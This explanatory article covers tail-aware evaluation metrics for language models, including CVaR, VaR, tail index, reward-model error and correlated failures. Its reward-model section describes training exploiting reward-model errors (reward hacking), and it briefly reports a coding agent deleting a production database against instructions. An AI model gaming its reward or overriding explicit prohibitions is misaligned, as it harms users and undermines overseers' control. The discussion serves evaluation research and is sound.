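# Tail-aware metrics for evaluating large language models: conditional value-at-risk and the tail of reward-model error

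## What averages, quantiles and tails say about a language model

Tail-aware metrics measure how bad a large language model's worst outputs are. They matter because a model that almost always behaves well but occasionally behaves very badly can have the same average score as one that never does anything terrible. Two metrics that recur in the literature are conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average over only the worst cases, and the tail index, which measures how quickly cases become rarer as they get worse. Statisticians developed the underlying methods for floods, insurance claims and trading losses, and researchers have applied them to language models since 2023.

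### From prompts to a distribution of scores

An evaluation needs a set of prompts, the model's answers to them and a scorer. A language model usually picks each token (a fragment of text) at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt can yield different answers, and the evaluator samples one or several. The scorer gives each answer a *severity score*, which is higher for worse answers. The scorer may be a person, a toxicity classifier, a second language model that acts as judge, or a simple count. For example, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, score runaway answers by the number of tokens in them.

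Once every answer has a score, the evaluator must decide how to summarise the distribution of scores. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) distinguish a *loss*, which is the score of one response, from a *risk*, which is a summary of the losses across the population. The mean is the simplest risk, and Zhou (2026) observes in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that almost every benchmark of safety or quality reports an average of some kind.

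*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied the full procedure to eleven models, giving each the same 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models, not shown which system had written each response, judged it for bias, fairness, ethics and reliability as a source of knowledge, and these judgments were combined into one severity score per prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a mean score of 0.46 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a mean of 0.45. Their averages were 3.50 and 3.78 over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of the 901, so Claude had a slightly better mean but a slightly worse tail. No other pair among the eleven models changes order between the two measures. The results show how much worse the worst cases are than the typical ones, but they are weak evidence that a tail metric would often reverse a ranking.

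A distribution of this kind depends on the model, the prompts and the scorer. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates of how often severe behaviour occurs varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, and they warn against treating such estimates as rates in actual use.

### Two models with the same mean

Suppose that an answer's severity is 0 if it is faultless, 2 if it is mildly bad and 100 if it is extremely bad. Model A scores 2 on every answer, while model B scores 0 on 98% of its answers and 100 on the other 2%. Both have a mean severity of 2.

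*Value-at-risk* (VaR) is a quantile of the severity scores. VaR at level 0.95 is the score that 95% of responses do not exceed. If we sort the responses from best to worst, it is the score 95% of the way through the list. That score is 2 for model A. For model B it is 0, because all of its failures are in the last 5% of the list. By this measure, model B looks safer.

The reason is that VaR does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it. If model B's failures scored 100,000 instead of 100, its VaR at 0.95 would still be 0. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe the VaR of a bank's portfolio as the smallest loss among the worst cases, and they argue that it is more natural to ask for the average loss in those cases. A quantile does suit some requirements. Zollo and colleagues imagine an organisation that wants at least 92.5% of a chatbot's answers to stay below a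 toxicity score of 0.05. The organisation can check this with VaR at level 0.925, though the requirement sets no limit on how toxic the other 7.5% can be.

*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average severity of a chosen worst share of responses, such as the worst 5%. In the queue, the walker continues from the 95% mark to the end and averages the scores. Model A's CVaR is again 2. The last 5% of model B's queue contains the 2% of all responses that score 100 and another 3% that score 0, so its CVaR is (2 × 100 + 3 × 0) / 5 = 40.

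Acerbi and Tasche's definition of CVaR counts scores tied at the VaR threshold only as far as they are needed to fill the chosen share. For model B the tied scores are the zeros, and the average of the worst 5% is 40. A common shorthand describes CVaR as the average of all scores at or above VaR. Model B's VaR is 0 and all its scores are at least 0, so the shorthand gives the plain mean, 2. Averaging only the scores strictly above VaR gives 100. Neither number is the average of the worst 5%. The three versions agree when scores vary continuously, but many scorers of language models use only a few whole or half-point values, so ties are normal.

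The choice of level also matters, as the figures for model B show. Model A's entry would be 2 in every cell.

| Level | Worst share of responses | VaR of model B | CVaR of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10% | 0 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0 | 40 |
| 0.98 | 2% | 0 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 | 100 |

VaR jumps from 0 to 100 when the level passes 0.98. CVaR rises continuously from the mean, its value when the "worst share" is everything, to the score of the failures. Acerbi and Tasche count this continuity among CVaR's advantages.

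Conditional value-at-risk is also called "expected shortfall", the term Acerbi and Tasche use, or "tail value-at-risk" (TVaR). When higher scores mean better quality, the average covers the lowest scores instead of the highest.

### How fast worse failures thin out

CVaR is a single average, so very different tails can have the same CVaR. The *tail index*, ξ (the Greek letter xi), describes the shape of the extreme tail. It is positive when the chance of a score exceeding some value falls only as a power of that value, so scores many times larger than any seen so far remain a practical concern. It is zero when the tail falls faster than any power but need not have an upper limit, as with the normal and exponential distributions. A negative index means that the tail has a finite upper limit.

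The estimated frequency of a rare event can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. In July 1997 a storm brought 4.63 inches of rain in one day to the gauge at Fort Collins, Colorado. Katz, Parlange and Naveau (2002), in *Statistics of extremes in hydrology*, estimated how often such a day should come, using only the records from 1900 to 1996. With a positive tail index, which the data favoured, they estimated one such day in about 51 years. When they forced the index to zero, the same records gave one in about 562 years. That difference matters to an engineer deciding how large a drain should be.

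Two language models with the same mean, VaR and CVaR can still produce extreme scores at very different rates. Suppose 5% of the responses from each of two models, C and D, score above 50, by an average of 10 points, and the other 95% of their scores are identical. Both models then have the same mean, a VaR of 50 and a CVaR of 60 at the 0.95 level. If model C's tail has an index of 0.5 and model D's is exponential, with an index of zero, model C will produce a score above 150 about once in 2,400 responses, and model D about once in 440,000. A test of 900 prompts would most likely contain no such response from either.

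We therefore need to measure separately how often a model fails, how bad its failures are on average, and how quickly failures become rarer as they get worse. An error rate measures how often the model fails. CVaR at a fixed level combines frequency with average severity, so model B would have had a CVaR of 80 if it had failed twice as often. The tail index measures only how quickly failures become rarer as they get worse.

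*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) reports two models with the same average error rate but different tails. Wang put 10,000 factual queries to 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had other language models score each response from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of queries. Wang described the tails with a slope from seismology that relates the number of earthquakes to their magnitude. The fitted slopes imply that each extra point of severity cuts the number of errors at least that severe by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 13 for Ministral-14B.

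The slope is not a tail index, because a scale that ends at 4 cannot measure how a tail behaves far out. It is also sensitive to the number of levels on the scale. Wang had specified in advance that the ranking of models by slope should correlate above 0.85 with the ranking on a coarser scale, but the correlation fell to 0.43 when the nine levels were reduced to seven, and to 0.16 with five. The equal error rates are reliable, and the two models probably differ somewhat in severity, but the exact factors depend heavily on how finely the judges graded.

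### Reward models and their errors

Users encounter the tail of a model's own answers. The tail of the reward model's error matters earlier, during training, when developers use that model to tell good answers from bad.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model trained to predict text. They collect people's judgments of its answers and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores any given response. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model stands in for the people, who could not rate every answer that training requires.

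The substitute is never exact. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, attribute this to too little data, human biases and other causes. They write the score, or proxy reward, as the sum of the response's true value, or utility, and an error term, so *reward-model error* is the proxy reward minus the utility. If an answer is worth 1 and the reward model gives it 9, the error is 8. Every possible response has some error, so the errors form a distribution, as severity scores do. The tail of that distribution consists of the rare responses that the reward model overrates enormously.

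Training pushes the language model toward high scores rather than sampling from this distribution at random. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model's error on it is large. Kwa and colleagues cite an agent that learned a racing video game from a faulty reward and scored highly without completing the course.

The usual precaution is a *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of its starting model. Developers maximise the average proxy reward minus a multiple of this divergence, which keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, where its errors should be small. But the divergence depends only on how the probabilities of responses have changed, not on the reward model's errors. A response with a very large error can therefore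 raise the average proxy reward even if the trained model makes it only slightly more probable. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail for this reason when the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that its tail falls more slowly than every exponential. This definition covers distributions with a positive tail index and also some with an index of zero, such as the lognormal.

The tail of reward-model error is harder to measure than the tail of severity scores because it requires the true value of each response, which no instrument can measure. Kwa and colleagues examined the distribution of rewards as a proxy. They argue that light-tailed rewards strongly suggest light-tailed errors, although exceptions are possible.

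### Where the tools come from

Bingham and Ostaszewski (2020), in *Extremes and regular variation*, trace the theory of extremes to a 1928 theorem by Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett, who showed that the largest value in a big sample can follow only three types of limiting law, corresponding to a positive, zero and negative tail index. The early applications were to floods. Emil Gumbel wrote in 1941 about estimating the average wait between floods of a given size, and the subject became much more important after the North Sea flood of 1953 killed many people in Britain and far more in the Netherlands. In the 1970s hydrologists developed methods that use every observation above a high threshold instead of only the largest of each year, and James Pickands gave them a theoretical basis in 1975.

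Insurers had the same problem with financial losses. *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory* (1997) applies threshold methods to large Danish fire losses to help price reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover their own largest claims. Banks meanwhile relied on VaR. After the heavy trading losses of the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee replaced VaR with expected shortfall in its 2016 international standard for bank capital, according to the committee's *The market risk framework* (2019).

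CVaR was the first of these metrics used to evaluate language models. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) borrowed it from finance and criticised the mean win rate, a popular summary of how often a model beats its rivals. In their comparison, Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate but close to last by every other ordering they tried. At about the same time, Zollo and colleagues used VaR and CVaR to choose among the instructions that a developer places before a user's query. The tail index followed in 2024, when Kwa and colleagues applied a standard estimator of it to reward models, and in 2026 Zhou tried the index on the toxicity of language models' answers. CVaR has since been used for longer tasks as well as single answers. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) deals with workflows in which one run takes several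 model calls and most runs end correctly, but a few end in a severe numerical error.

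## Whether rare severe failures should drive an evaluation

An evaluator who has both a mean and a CVaR for each of several models must still decide which metric to use to choose among them. The main argument for tail metrics is that a released model answers far more questions than any test contains, and some of its mistakes cannot be undone. The arguments against them are that a properly measured average already includes the severe failures, and that a number computed from 5% of the answers does not measure the other 95%.

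### Reasons to give the tail extra weight

An average lets good answers offset bad ones. That is reasonable when someone can repair the harm, as with a wrong restaurant address, but less so when nobody can. Abhishek and colleagues justify their use of CVaR by pointing to fields such as healthcare, hiring and criminal justice, where a rare failure can do irreversible harm. A wrong risk assessment can keep someone in prison, and correct assessments of other people do not make up for that.

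*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to agents, language models that act through software tools. It mentions Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The study measures agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, but leaves safety out of the overall average because an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe in the other 1% could otherwise still score well. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses too large for insurers to cover.

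Scale is another reason to consider rare severe failures. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that evaluations may cover thousands of queries, while deployed models may process billions a day. If one answer in a million is seriously harmful, a test of 1,000 answers has a 0.1% chance of including one, but a service that gives a billion answers a day will produce about 1,000 of them daily. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) concludes that large-scale use can make low-probability events eventually certain.

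Scale is a good reason to look for rare failures, but a weaker reason to give them extra weight, because it multiplies common mild errors by the same factor as rare severe ones. If failures are independent, scale also makes the total harm more predictable, because the total stays close to the number of answers times the mean harm per answer.

However, failures may not be independent. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so an input that causes one copy to fail is likely to cause the others to fail too. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that this undermines the common engineering practice of adding a second system as a backup.

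Suppose that 1,000 firms use a model for a year and that each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million through its mistakes. The expected total loss is $10 million. If the losses are independent, the average total over the worst 1% of years is about $19 million. If either all the firms lose the money or none do, the expected total is still $10 million, but the total is zero in 99% of years and $1 billion in the remaining 1%.

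Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for the cases in between. Let N models each make errors with variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two models. The variance of the average error is then

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not, so adding models never brings the variance below ρσ². Ross and colleagues estimated this floor by giving 64 trading scenarios to seven language models. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the true value, then compared the remainder. A single model had a variance of 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such models would eliminate only about half of the variance.

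The correlation was higher between more capable models. Sharing a developer made no significant difference, whereas *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same company, as well as between larger models. Ross and colleagues had only 21 pairs, all drawn from the same seven models, so their result is weak evidence against a developer effect.

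They also simulated a market for a single asset. Prices stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, so shared behaviour helped when the models had accurate information. The result reversed when every model read the same misleading commentary, which claimed that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market of random traders. The simulation is simple and the misinformation was deliberately uniform, but it shows that the same correlation can reduce or increase risk.

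Insurers have a direct interest in this problem. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that the industry could handle one $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims from one AI provider's error. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* covers a report that Kalinich co-wrote, and notes that some in the industry consider such warnings overstated and point out that AIUC stands to gain commercially from the growth of specialist AI cover.

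A CVaR computed over single responses does not detect correlated losses, because it has the same value whether the failures all happen on one day or are spread over a year. The argument from correlation therefore supports a tail measure of the *total* loss over some period or group of users. Computing that measure requires information that a list of scored answers does not contain.

Deliberate search can also make rare failures more common than they were in the test. An evaluator usually draws prompts from a fixed set, but an attacker can keep trying until something works. If a trick succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, a test of 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of finding nothing, while an attacker who makes 100,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Training can have the same effect when it raises the probability of responses that the reward model overrates, as in the results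 of Kwa and colleagues. CVaR does not correct for either change, because it uses the same test frequencies as the mean.

Finally, a person who knew the whole distribution of outcomes might still care about more than its mean. Models A and B above have the same mean severity, but a risk-averse person would prefer A, which never gives an extremely bad answer. Nitsure and colleagues use a theorem from finance that covers all risk-averse people. If one model's average over its worst x% of outcomes is at least as good as another's for every x, then no risk-averse person prefers the second model. This condition is called second-order stochastic dominance.

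The theorem also gives a reason to pair the mean with CVaR instead of the more familiar standard deviation, which penalises unusually good results as well as bad ones. Suppose one model always scores 0 for quality and another scores 0 or 10 with equal probability. The second is never worse, but its mean and standard deviation are both 5, so a rule that subtracts two standard deviations from the mean gives it −5 and selects the first. If one model never scores below another, a rule that combines the mean with CVaR will not rank it lower.

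### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of easy questions, provides recent evidence that averages can hide unreliable behaviour. It tested 18 models on tasks such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original prompt and three variants that test the same skill with different details.

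The researchers sampled six answers to each prompt and calculated two main figures, the chance that a single answer is correct (ordinary accuracy) and the chance that four answers to each of the four prompts in a family, 16 in all, are correct. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on the first measure. On the second, they averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gaps between models were also larger on the second measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single answer and 29.4 points behind when all 16 had to be correct.

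Much of the drop occurs because a longer run of answers offers more chances to fail. Gemini 4 Carbon answered correctly 95.6% of the time. If each answer had failed independently at that rate, only about 49% of families would have passed, but 80.5% did because the model tended to fail repeatedly on the same prompts. Failures on *different* prompts in a family were nearly independent. Kelly and colleagues calculate that full independence between prompts would have given a pass rate of 77.4%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six samples and half from prompts that it sometimes answered correctly. Asking again would help only with the second kind.

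The average was still a good guide to which model was more reliable, but a much worse guide to how large the differences were. If we rank the 18 models by the stricter measure instead of single-try accuracy, only two neighbouring pairs change places.

The benchmark also measures how often models fail but not how severe the failures are. An error in counting mugs and a dangerous instruction would each count as one wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues found that about 40% of the failed cases they examined were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. They chose prompts that at least one model had already failed, so the rates do not describe everyday use. Single human attempts at the original prompts were correct 90.8% of the time, but nobody asked the same person to repeat a prompt or try its variants. The results are still good evidence for reporting consistency.

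Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy and consistency diverged more when they ran 15 models as agents. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved a great deal but overall reliability improved only slightly, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Part of this may be due to how they measured consistency. An agent that succeeds on a task with frequency p scores (2p − 1)², so an agent that always fails receives a perfect score of 1.

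### The expected-cost objection

If the severity score is the true cost of each answer, and test prompts occur in the same proportions as prompts in use, the mean is the expected cost per answer. It includes every failure in proportion to its frequency and cost. For example, a failure that happens once in 100,000 answers and costs $10 million adds $100 to the mean. Under these conditions, an organisation that can absorb its losses and wants the lowest total cost has no reason to use CVaR.

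Some arguments for tail metrics are really about poor severity scales. Abhishek and colleagues recommend CVaR for settings where rare, severe failures "dominate expected harm". If scores were proportional to harm, the mean would reflect that dominance. But Abhishek and colleagues treat their scores as meaningful only for ranking responses, so a response that scores twice as high need not be twice as harmful.

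The safety measure in Rabanser and colleagues' study has a similar problem. It equals 1 minus the probability of a violation times its expected severity, so it depends only on expected harm. The severity weights are 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks also scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. The two agents tie because the scale treats a catastrophe as only four times as bad as a minor violation, not because the measure uses an average. A weight of 10,000 for catastrophes would have separated them.

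In practice, the conditions for the objection seldom hold. There is no agreed price for a wrongful arrest, and test prompts rarely match the prompts that users will send. The test may also contain no disasters. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers, in which case the sample mean omits the $100. Switching to CVaR doesn't solve this last problem, because CVaR computed from the same answers omits the $100 too. Evaluators need better ways to estimate failures they haven't seen.

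A better reply is that some losses do harm out of proportion to their size. A $10 million loss that bankrupts a company harms its owners, staff and customers more than ten losses of $1 million spread over a decade. Someone who prefers expected cost can still use the mean by scoring the ruinous loss as more severe. The disagreement is then about whether to build risk aversion into the scores or into the summary statistic. Adjusting the scores is more precise, but it requires a judgment about every size of loss. CVaR requires only a choice of level, but it is cruder because it gives equal weight to everything inside the tail and none to anything outside it.

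### What CVaR leaves out

CVaR at 0.95 averages only the worst 5% of answers, so it does not depend on how the rest score as long as they remain better than those. A model could go from faultless to irritating on most questions without changing its CVaR. The usual remedy is to report the mean as well, and Nitsure and colleagues' framework pairs the two partly for this reason.

The same issue arises when developers train a model to minimise CVaR. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk*, conclude that this training makes a model better calibrated on cases with high losses but worse calibrated on the others. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the events it gives an 80% chance should happen.

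Their derivation supports a slightly weaker conclusion. Let α be the level, T the average loss in the tail and R the average loss in the rest. The mean loss is (1 − α)T + αR. Verma and colleagues write CVaR as this mean plus α(T − R), and then split each loss into a calibration error and a term for how well the predictions separate the outcomes. The negative sign in front of R does not mean that training rewards bad predictions outside the tail, because the αR in the mean cancels it and the sum is T. Losses outside the tail therefore don't affect the CVaR objective, though calibration there may get worse if improving the tail requires a trade-off.

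Verma and colleagues' simulation did not show a drawback to training on CVaR. They generated 5,000 artificial patients, of whom 20% had a disease, and trained a simple classifier first on the mean loss and then on CVaR. Switching to CVaR reduced the calibration error from 6.44% to 3.67% overall, and from 21.08% to 7.53% among patients with the disease. But they used a level of 0.30, so the "tail" was the worst 70% of cases, and training could neglect only the remaining 30%. A level of 0.95 would leave 95% of cases outside the tail. Verma and colleagues suggest that CVaR may be a poor choice for training a general-purpose language model but useful for fine-tuning one for a specific safety-critical task.

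The choice of level is also somewhat arbitrary, and it can determine which model looks better. Suppose model E scores 30 on 10% of its answers, model F scores 100 on 2%, and both score 0 on the rest.

| Measure | Model E | Model F | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2 | F |
| CVaR at 0.90 | 30 | 20 | F |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 30 | 40 | E |

Using the mean is also a choice of level, since the mean is CVaR at level zero. An evaluator can fix the level before seeing any results, or report several levels and state that the ranking depends on them. Sometimes the intended use suggests a level. A company that must be able to survive one bad month in twenty has a reason to use the 0.95 level, though it should apply it to monthly losses and not to single answers.

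Scoring errors cause more trouble in the tail than in the mean. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are severe failures and an automated judge identifies all of them. If the judge also wrongly marks 2% of the other 990 as severe, an error rate that would be good for most purposes, about 20 of the 30 answers it marks as severe will be mistakes.

Two benchmarks show that faults in a test can look like model failures. Kelly and colleagues started with prompts that models had failed and removed the families whose original prompt people could not reliably solve. They then discarded 115 of the remaining 251 because an audit found ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or similar faults. Many of the apparent model failures may therefore have been faults in the test. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, because an earlier study had found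 errors in them.

Scoring errors in the tail are easier to fix because the tail is small. A person could read the 45 or so worst answers of a model in Abhishek and colleagues' study in an afternoon. Careful checking also works. When Kelly and colleagues had another model review the wrong answers on their final benchmark, it flagged only 3% of them as potentially correct. But reading the worst-scored answers removes only false alarms and misses severe failures that the judge scored as harmless, so the evaluator should also read a random sample of the other answers.

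A model can also improve its tail by refusing to answer. Abhishek and colleagues warn that low measured risk in their study may reflect refusal or evasion instead of safe help. Refusals also lower mean severity, but CVaR is easier to lower this way because a model needs to refuse only the few prompts on which it does worst. One solution is to count unnecessary refusals as failures. Kelly and colleagues do this because their questions are harmless, and it worsens Claude Opus 5.5's result on the strict measure by 4.4 percentage points, although the model refused only 1.6% of the time. A refusal may be the right answer to a dangerous request, so for those requests it works better to measure helpfulness separately, on legitimate requests.

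Small harms can add up to more than large ones. Suppose a model gives a million answers, with a $1 mistake in 30% of them and a $10,000 mistake in one of every 100,000. The small mistakes cost $300,000 in total and the large ones $100,000. An evaluation focused on the tail would lead engineers to work on the smaller problem. That focus would be justified only if the large losses fell on people who could not bear them.

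### Choosing a measure for a particular use

The arguments on both sides depend on facts about how people will use the model, and those facts can guide the choice of measure.

| Facts about the use | Main measure | Report alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Costs are known, failures are independent, and whoever bears the losses can absorb them | Mean cost | The largest losses observed |
| All failures are about equally bad, or a single one spoils the task | Failure rate | Consistency over repeated attempts |
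| Severity varies widely, and large losses hurt more than in proportion to their size | CVaR | The mean and the refusal rate |
| One failure could do harm that nobody can repair | A hard limit on the probability of that failure | The evidence that the model meets the limit |

Many uses need more than one row of the table. A medical assistant might have to meet a hard limit on fatal advice before anyone compares its average quality. The choice of metric also depends on human supervision. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful when a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone. A reviewer who catches most severe errors makes severe harm rarer, which strengthens the case for using the mean.

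Hard limits are common in other industries. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Such limits are hard to verify for a language model by testing alone. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 answers, an evaluator would need about 300,000 answers with no failures. Abhishek and colleagues propose a limit that is easier to verify, accepting only models whose CVaR is below a chosen value. In their results, one of the eleven models would pass a limit of 3, and five would pass a limit of 4. A model can still pass a CVaR limit despite an occasional catastrophic failure if the other answers in the tail are mild enough, so a CVaR limit cannot replace a limit on catastrophic failures.

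Suppose a retailer that expects a million refund requests a year is choosing between two models. Model E makes a $30 mistake on 10% of requests, and model F makes a $100 mistake on 2%. F has the lower expected annual cost, at $2 million compared with $3 million for E, but E has the lower CVaR at 0.95, at $30 per request compared with $40 for F.

If the mistakes are independent, the retailer should choose F. Its annual cost will almost always be within $50,000 of $2 million, and its higher CVaR per request doesn't matter in practice. Suppose instead that F's mistakes all come from a single fault that affects every request in 2% of years and none in the others, while E's mistakes remain independent. F's expected annual cost is still $2 million, but a bad year costs $100 million. CVaR at 0.95 for the *annual* cost is $40 million for F and about $3 million for E. A retailer with reserves of $20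 million would do better with E, even though its expected cost is $1 million a year higher.

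## Choosing the severity score and the prompts

The retailer can score mistakes in dollars and knows which requests its customers send. Most evaluators have neither advantage, so they must choose a scorer, a scale and a set of prompts. Each choice can change a model's CVaR or tail index even if the model stays the same.

### Variation across prompts and across answers

A severe answer can be rare because few prompts trigger it, or because many prompts trigger it only occasionally. Suppose severe answers score 100 and all others score 0. Model G has a 1% chance of giving a severe answer to any prompt. Model H always gives severe answers to 1% of prompts and never to the others. An evaluator who samples one answer to each of 1,000 prompts will see about ten severe answers from either model and cannot tell the models apart.

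The law of total variance separates the two kinds of variation. If S is the score of an answer to prompt x, then

Var(S) = Var[E(S | x)] + E[Var(S | x)].

The first term is the variance of the prompts' average scores, and the second is the average variance among answers to the same prompt. Both models have a total variance of 99, but it comes entirely from the second term for G and from the first for H. Sampling only one answer per prompt lets us estimate the total but not the two terms separately.

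Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated both terms by sampling several answers to each question. When two models were compared on the same questions, sampling answers usually added more noise than choosing questions. Averaging several answers to each question therefore makes small differences in mean accuracy easier to detect, but it changes what a tail metric measures.

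| What the evaluator scores | CVaR at 0.95, model G | CVaR at 0.95, model H |
|---|---|---|
| Each single answer | 20 | 20 |
| The average of many answers to each prompt | 1 | 20 |
| The worst of ten answers to each prompt | 100 | 20 |

A prompt's severity score can come from a single answer, which suits a user who asks once, or from the worst of ten answers, which suits an attacker who keeps trying. Averaging over the answers helps developers find the prompts that reliably produce bad ones.

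Published tail estimates differ in which sources of variation they include. Eshra and colleagues used greedy decoding for open-weight models, choosing the most likely token at every step, so those tails reflect only variation between prompts. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they used the providers' random sampling, so those tails also include random variation in the answers to each prompt. Abhishek and colleagues took one answer per prompt from each model. Differences between prompts explained 25.8% of the variance in their scores, and differences between models explained 13.9%. The other 60% combines each model's particular weaknesses with random variation in its answers, which their data cannot separate.

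In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) held each prompt fixed and studied the answers. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests, such as a request for an email that would trick people into revealing their banking details. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, and Qwen to 63.9%.

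Errors by the automated judge could inflate such figures. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests. The judge probably made fewer errors than that, since it flagged another model's answers to only 17.9% of requests. However, its error rate may differ between that model, Olmo-3-7B, and others.

### How the prompts define the tail

Suppose the answers to 50 of 1,000 prompts score 100 and the rest score 0. CVaR at 0.95 is then 100. If the evaluator adds 4,000 easy prompts whose answers also score 0, the same 50 answers make up 1% of the total and CVaR falls to 20.

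Eshra and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They generated prompts with a random procedure that picks 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model, and tested two larger models on prompts from two surrogates. Qwen3.8-27B fell into endless repetition on 5.0% of prompts from one surrogate and 0.09% from the other. For Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the rates were 5.7% and 0.6%. Nemotron's rate was higher on both sets, by a factor of 1.2 on the first and 7 on the second.

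Even the wording of a request can affect how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of their harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer. For the most harmful of the 25 paraphrases, the estimate was 19%. The worst paraphrase exaggerates the typical change, but a single wording is still a poor guide to how a model handles a request.

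An evaluator can include several wordings of a request and give each a fraction of the request's weight. Without these weights, two troublesome requests with 25 wordings each could fill the worst 5% of a 1,000-prompt test. To estimate a rate in actual use, the evaluator must also sample users' queries at random or weight the prompts to match their real proportions. The evaluator can still compare models by giving them all the same set of difficult prompts, but the CVaR then describes only the worst part of that set.

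### What scorers do at the extreme

A scorer that works well on typical answers may fail on the strange ones found in the tail. Each kind of scorer tends to make different errors.

| Scorer | Range | Upper limit | Likely errors among the worst scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 0 to 1 | Scores bunch just below 1 | Swearing in harmless or quoted text |
| Language-model judge | A few levels, such as 1 to 10 | Many ties at the top level | Mistakes that several judges share |
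| Reward model, with the sign reversed | Any number | None | Harmless text that mentions certain groups |
| Token likelihood | 0 upwards | None | Code, boilerplate and stray markers |
| Human ratings | A few levels | Many ties at the top level | Disagreement about what counts as severe |
| Measured cost | 0 upwards, in tokens or money | Any cap on length or spending | Expensive answers that do no other harm |

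Zhou printed some of the answers that two scorers rated worst. The toxicity classifier Detoxify gave a fictional murder threat, a sports fan's rant and a quoted argument scores between 0.995 and 0.998. All three contain swearing, but they would hardly do equal harm. The other scorer measured how improbable each token was under a second language model. Its worst answers included a fragment of web-page code and a stub that ended in a stray marker, which were surprising but not dangerous.

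Reward models are trained by comparing two answers to the same prompt, which determines only the difference between their scores. A reward model could add 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt and still predict the same preferences. So the lowest rewards in a test may come from prompts with low baselines rather than from bad answers. Subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt removes the baseline.

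Reward models' extreme scores can also reflect bias. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. One model gave "LOVE" about 4.6. Its lowest-ranked tokens scored about −9.6 and included "killers" and "massacres", but also "pathologist" and a term for Black people. The researchers found that reward models systematically undervalued references to several minority groups, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful text. The test shows which one-word answers get extreme scores, but not how often full answers get them. The models also disagreed considerably, even when from the same developer, so a different reward model could put different answers in the tail.

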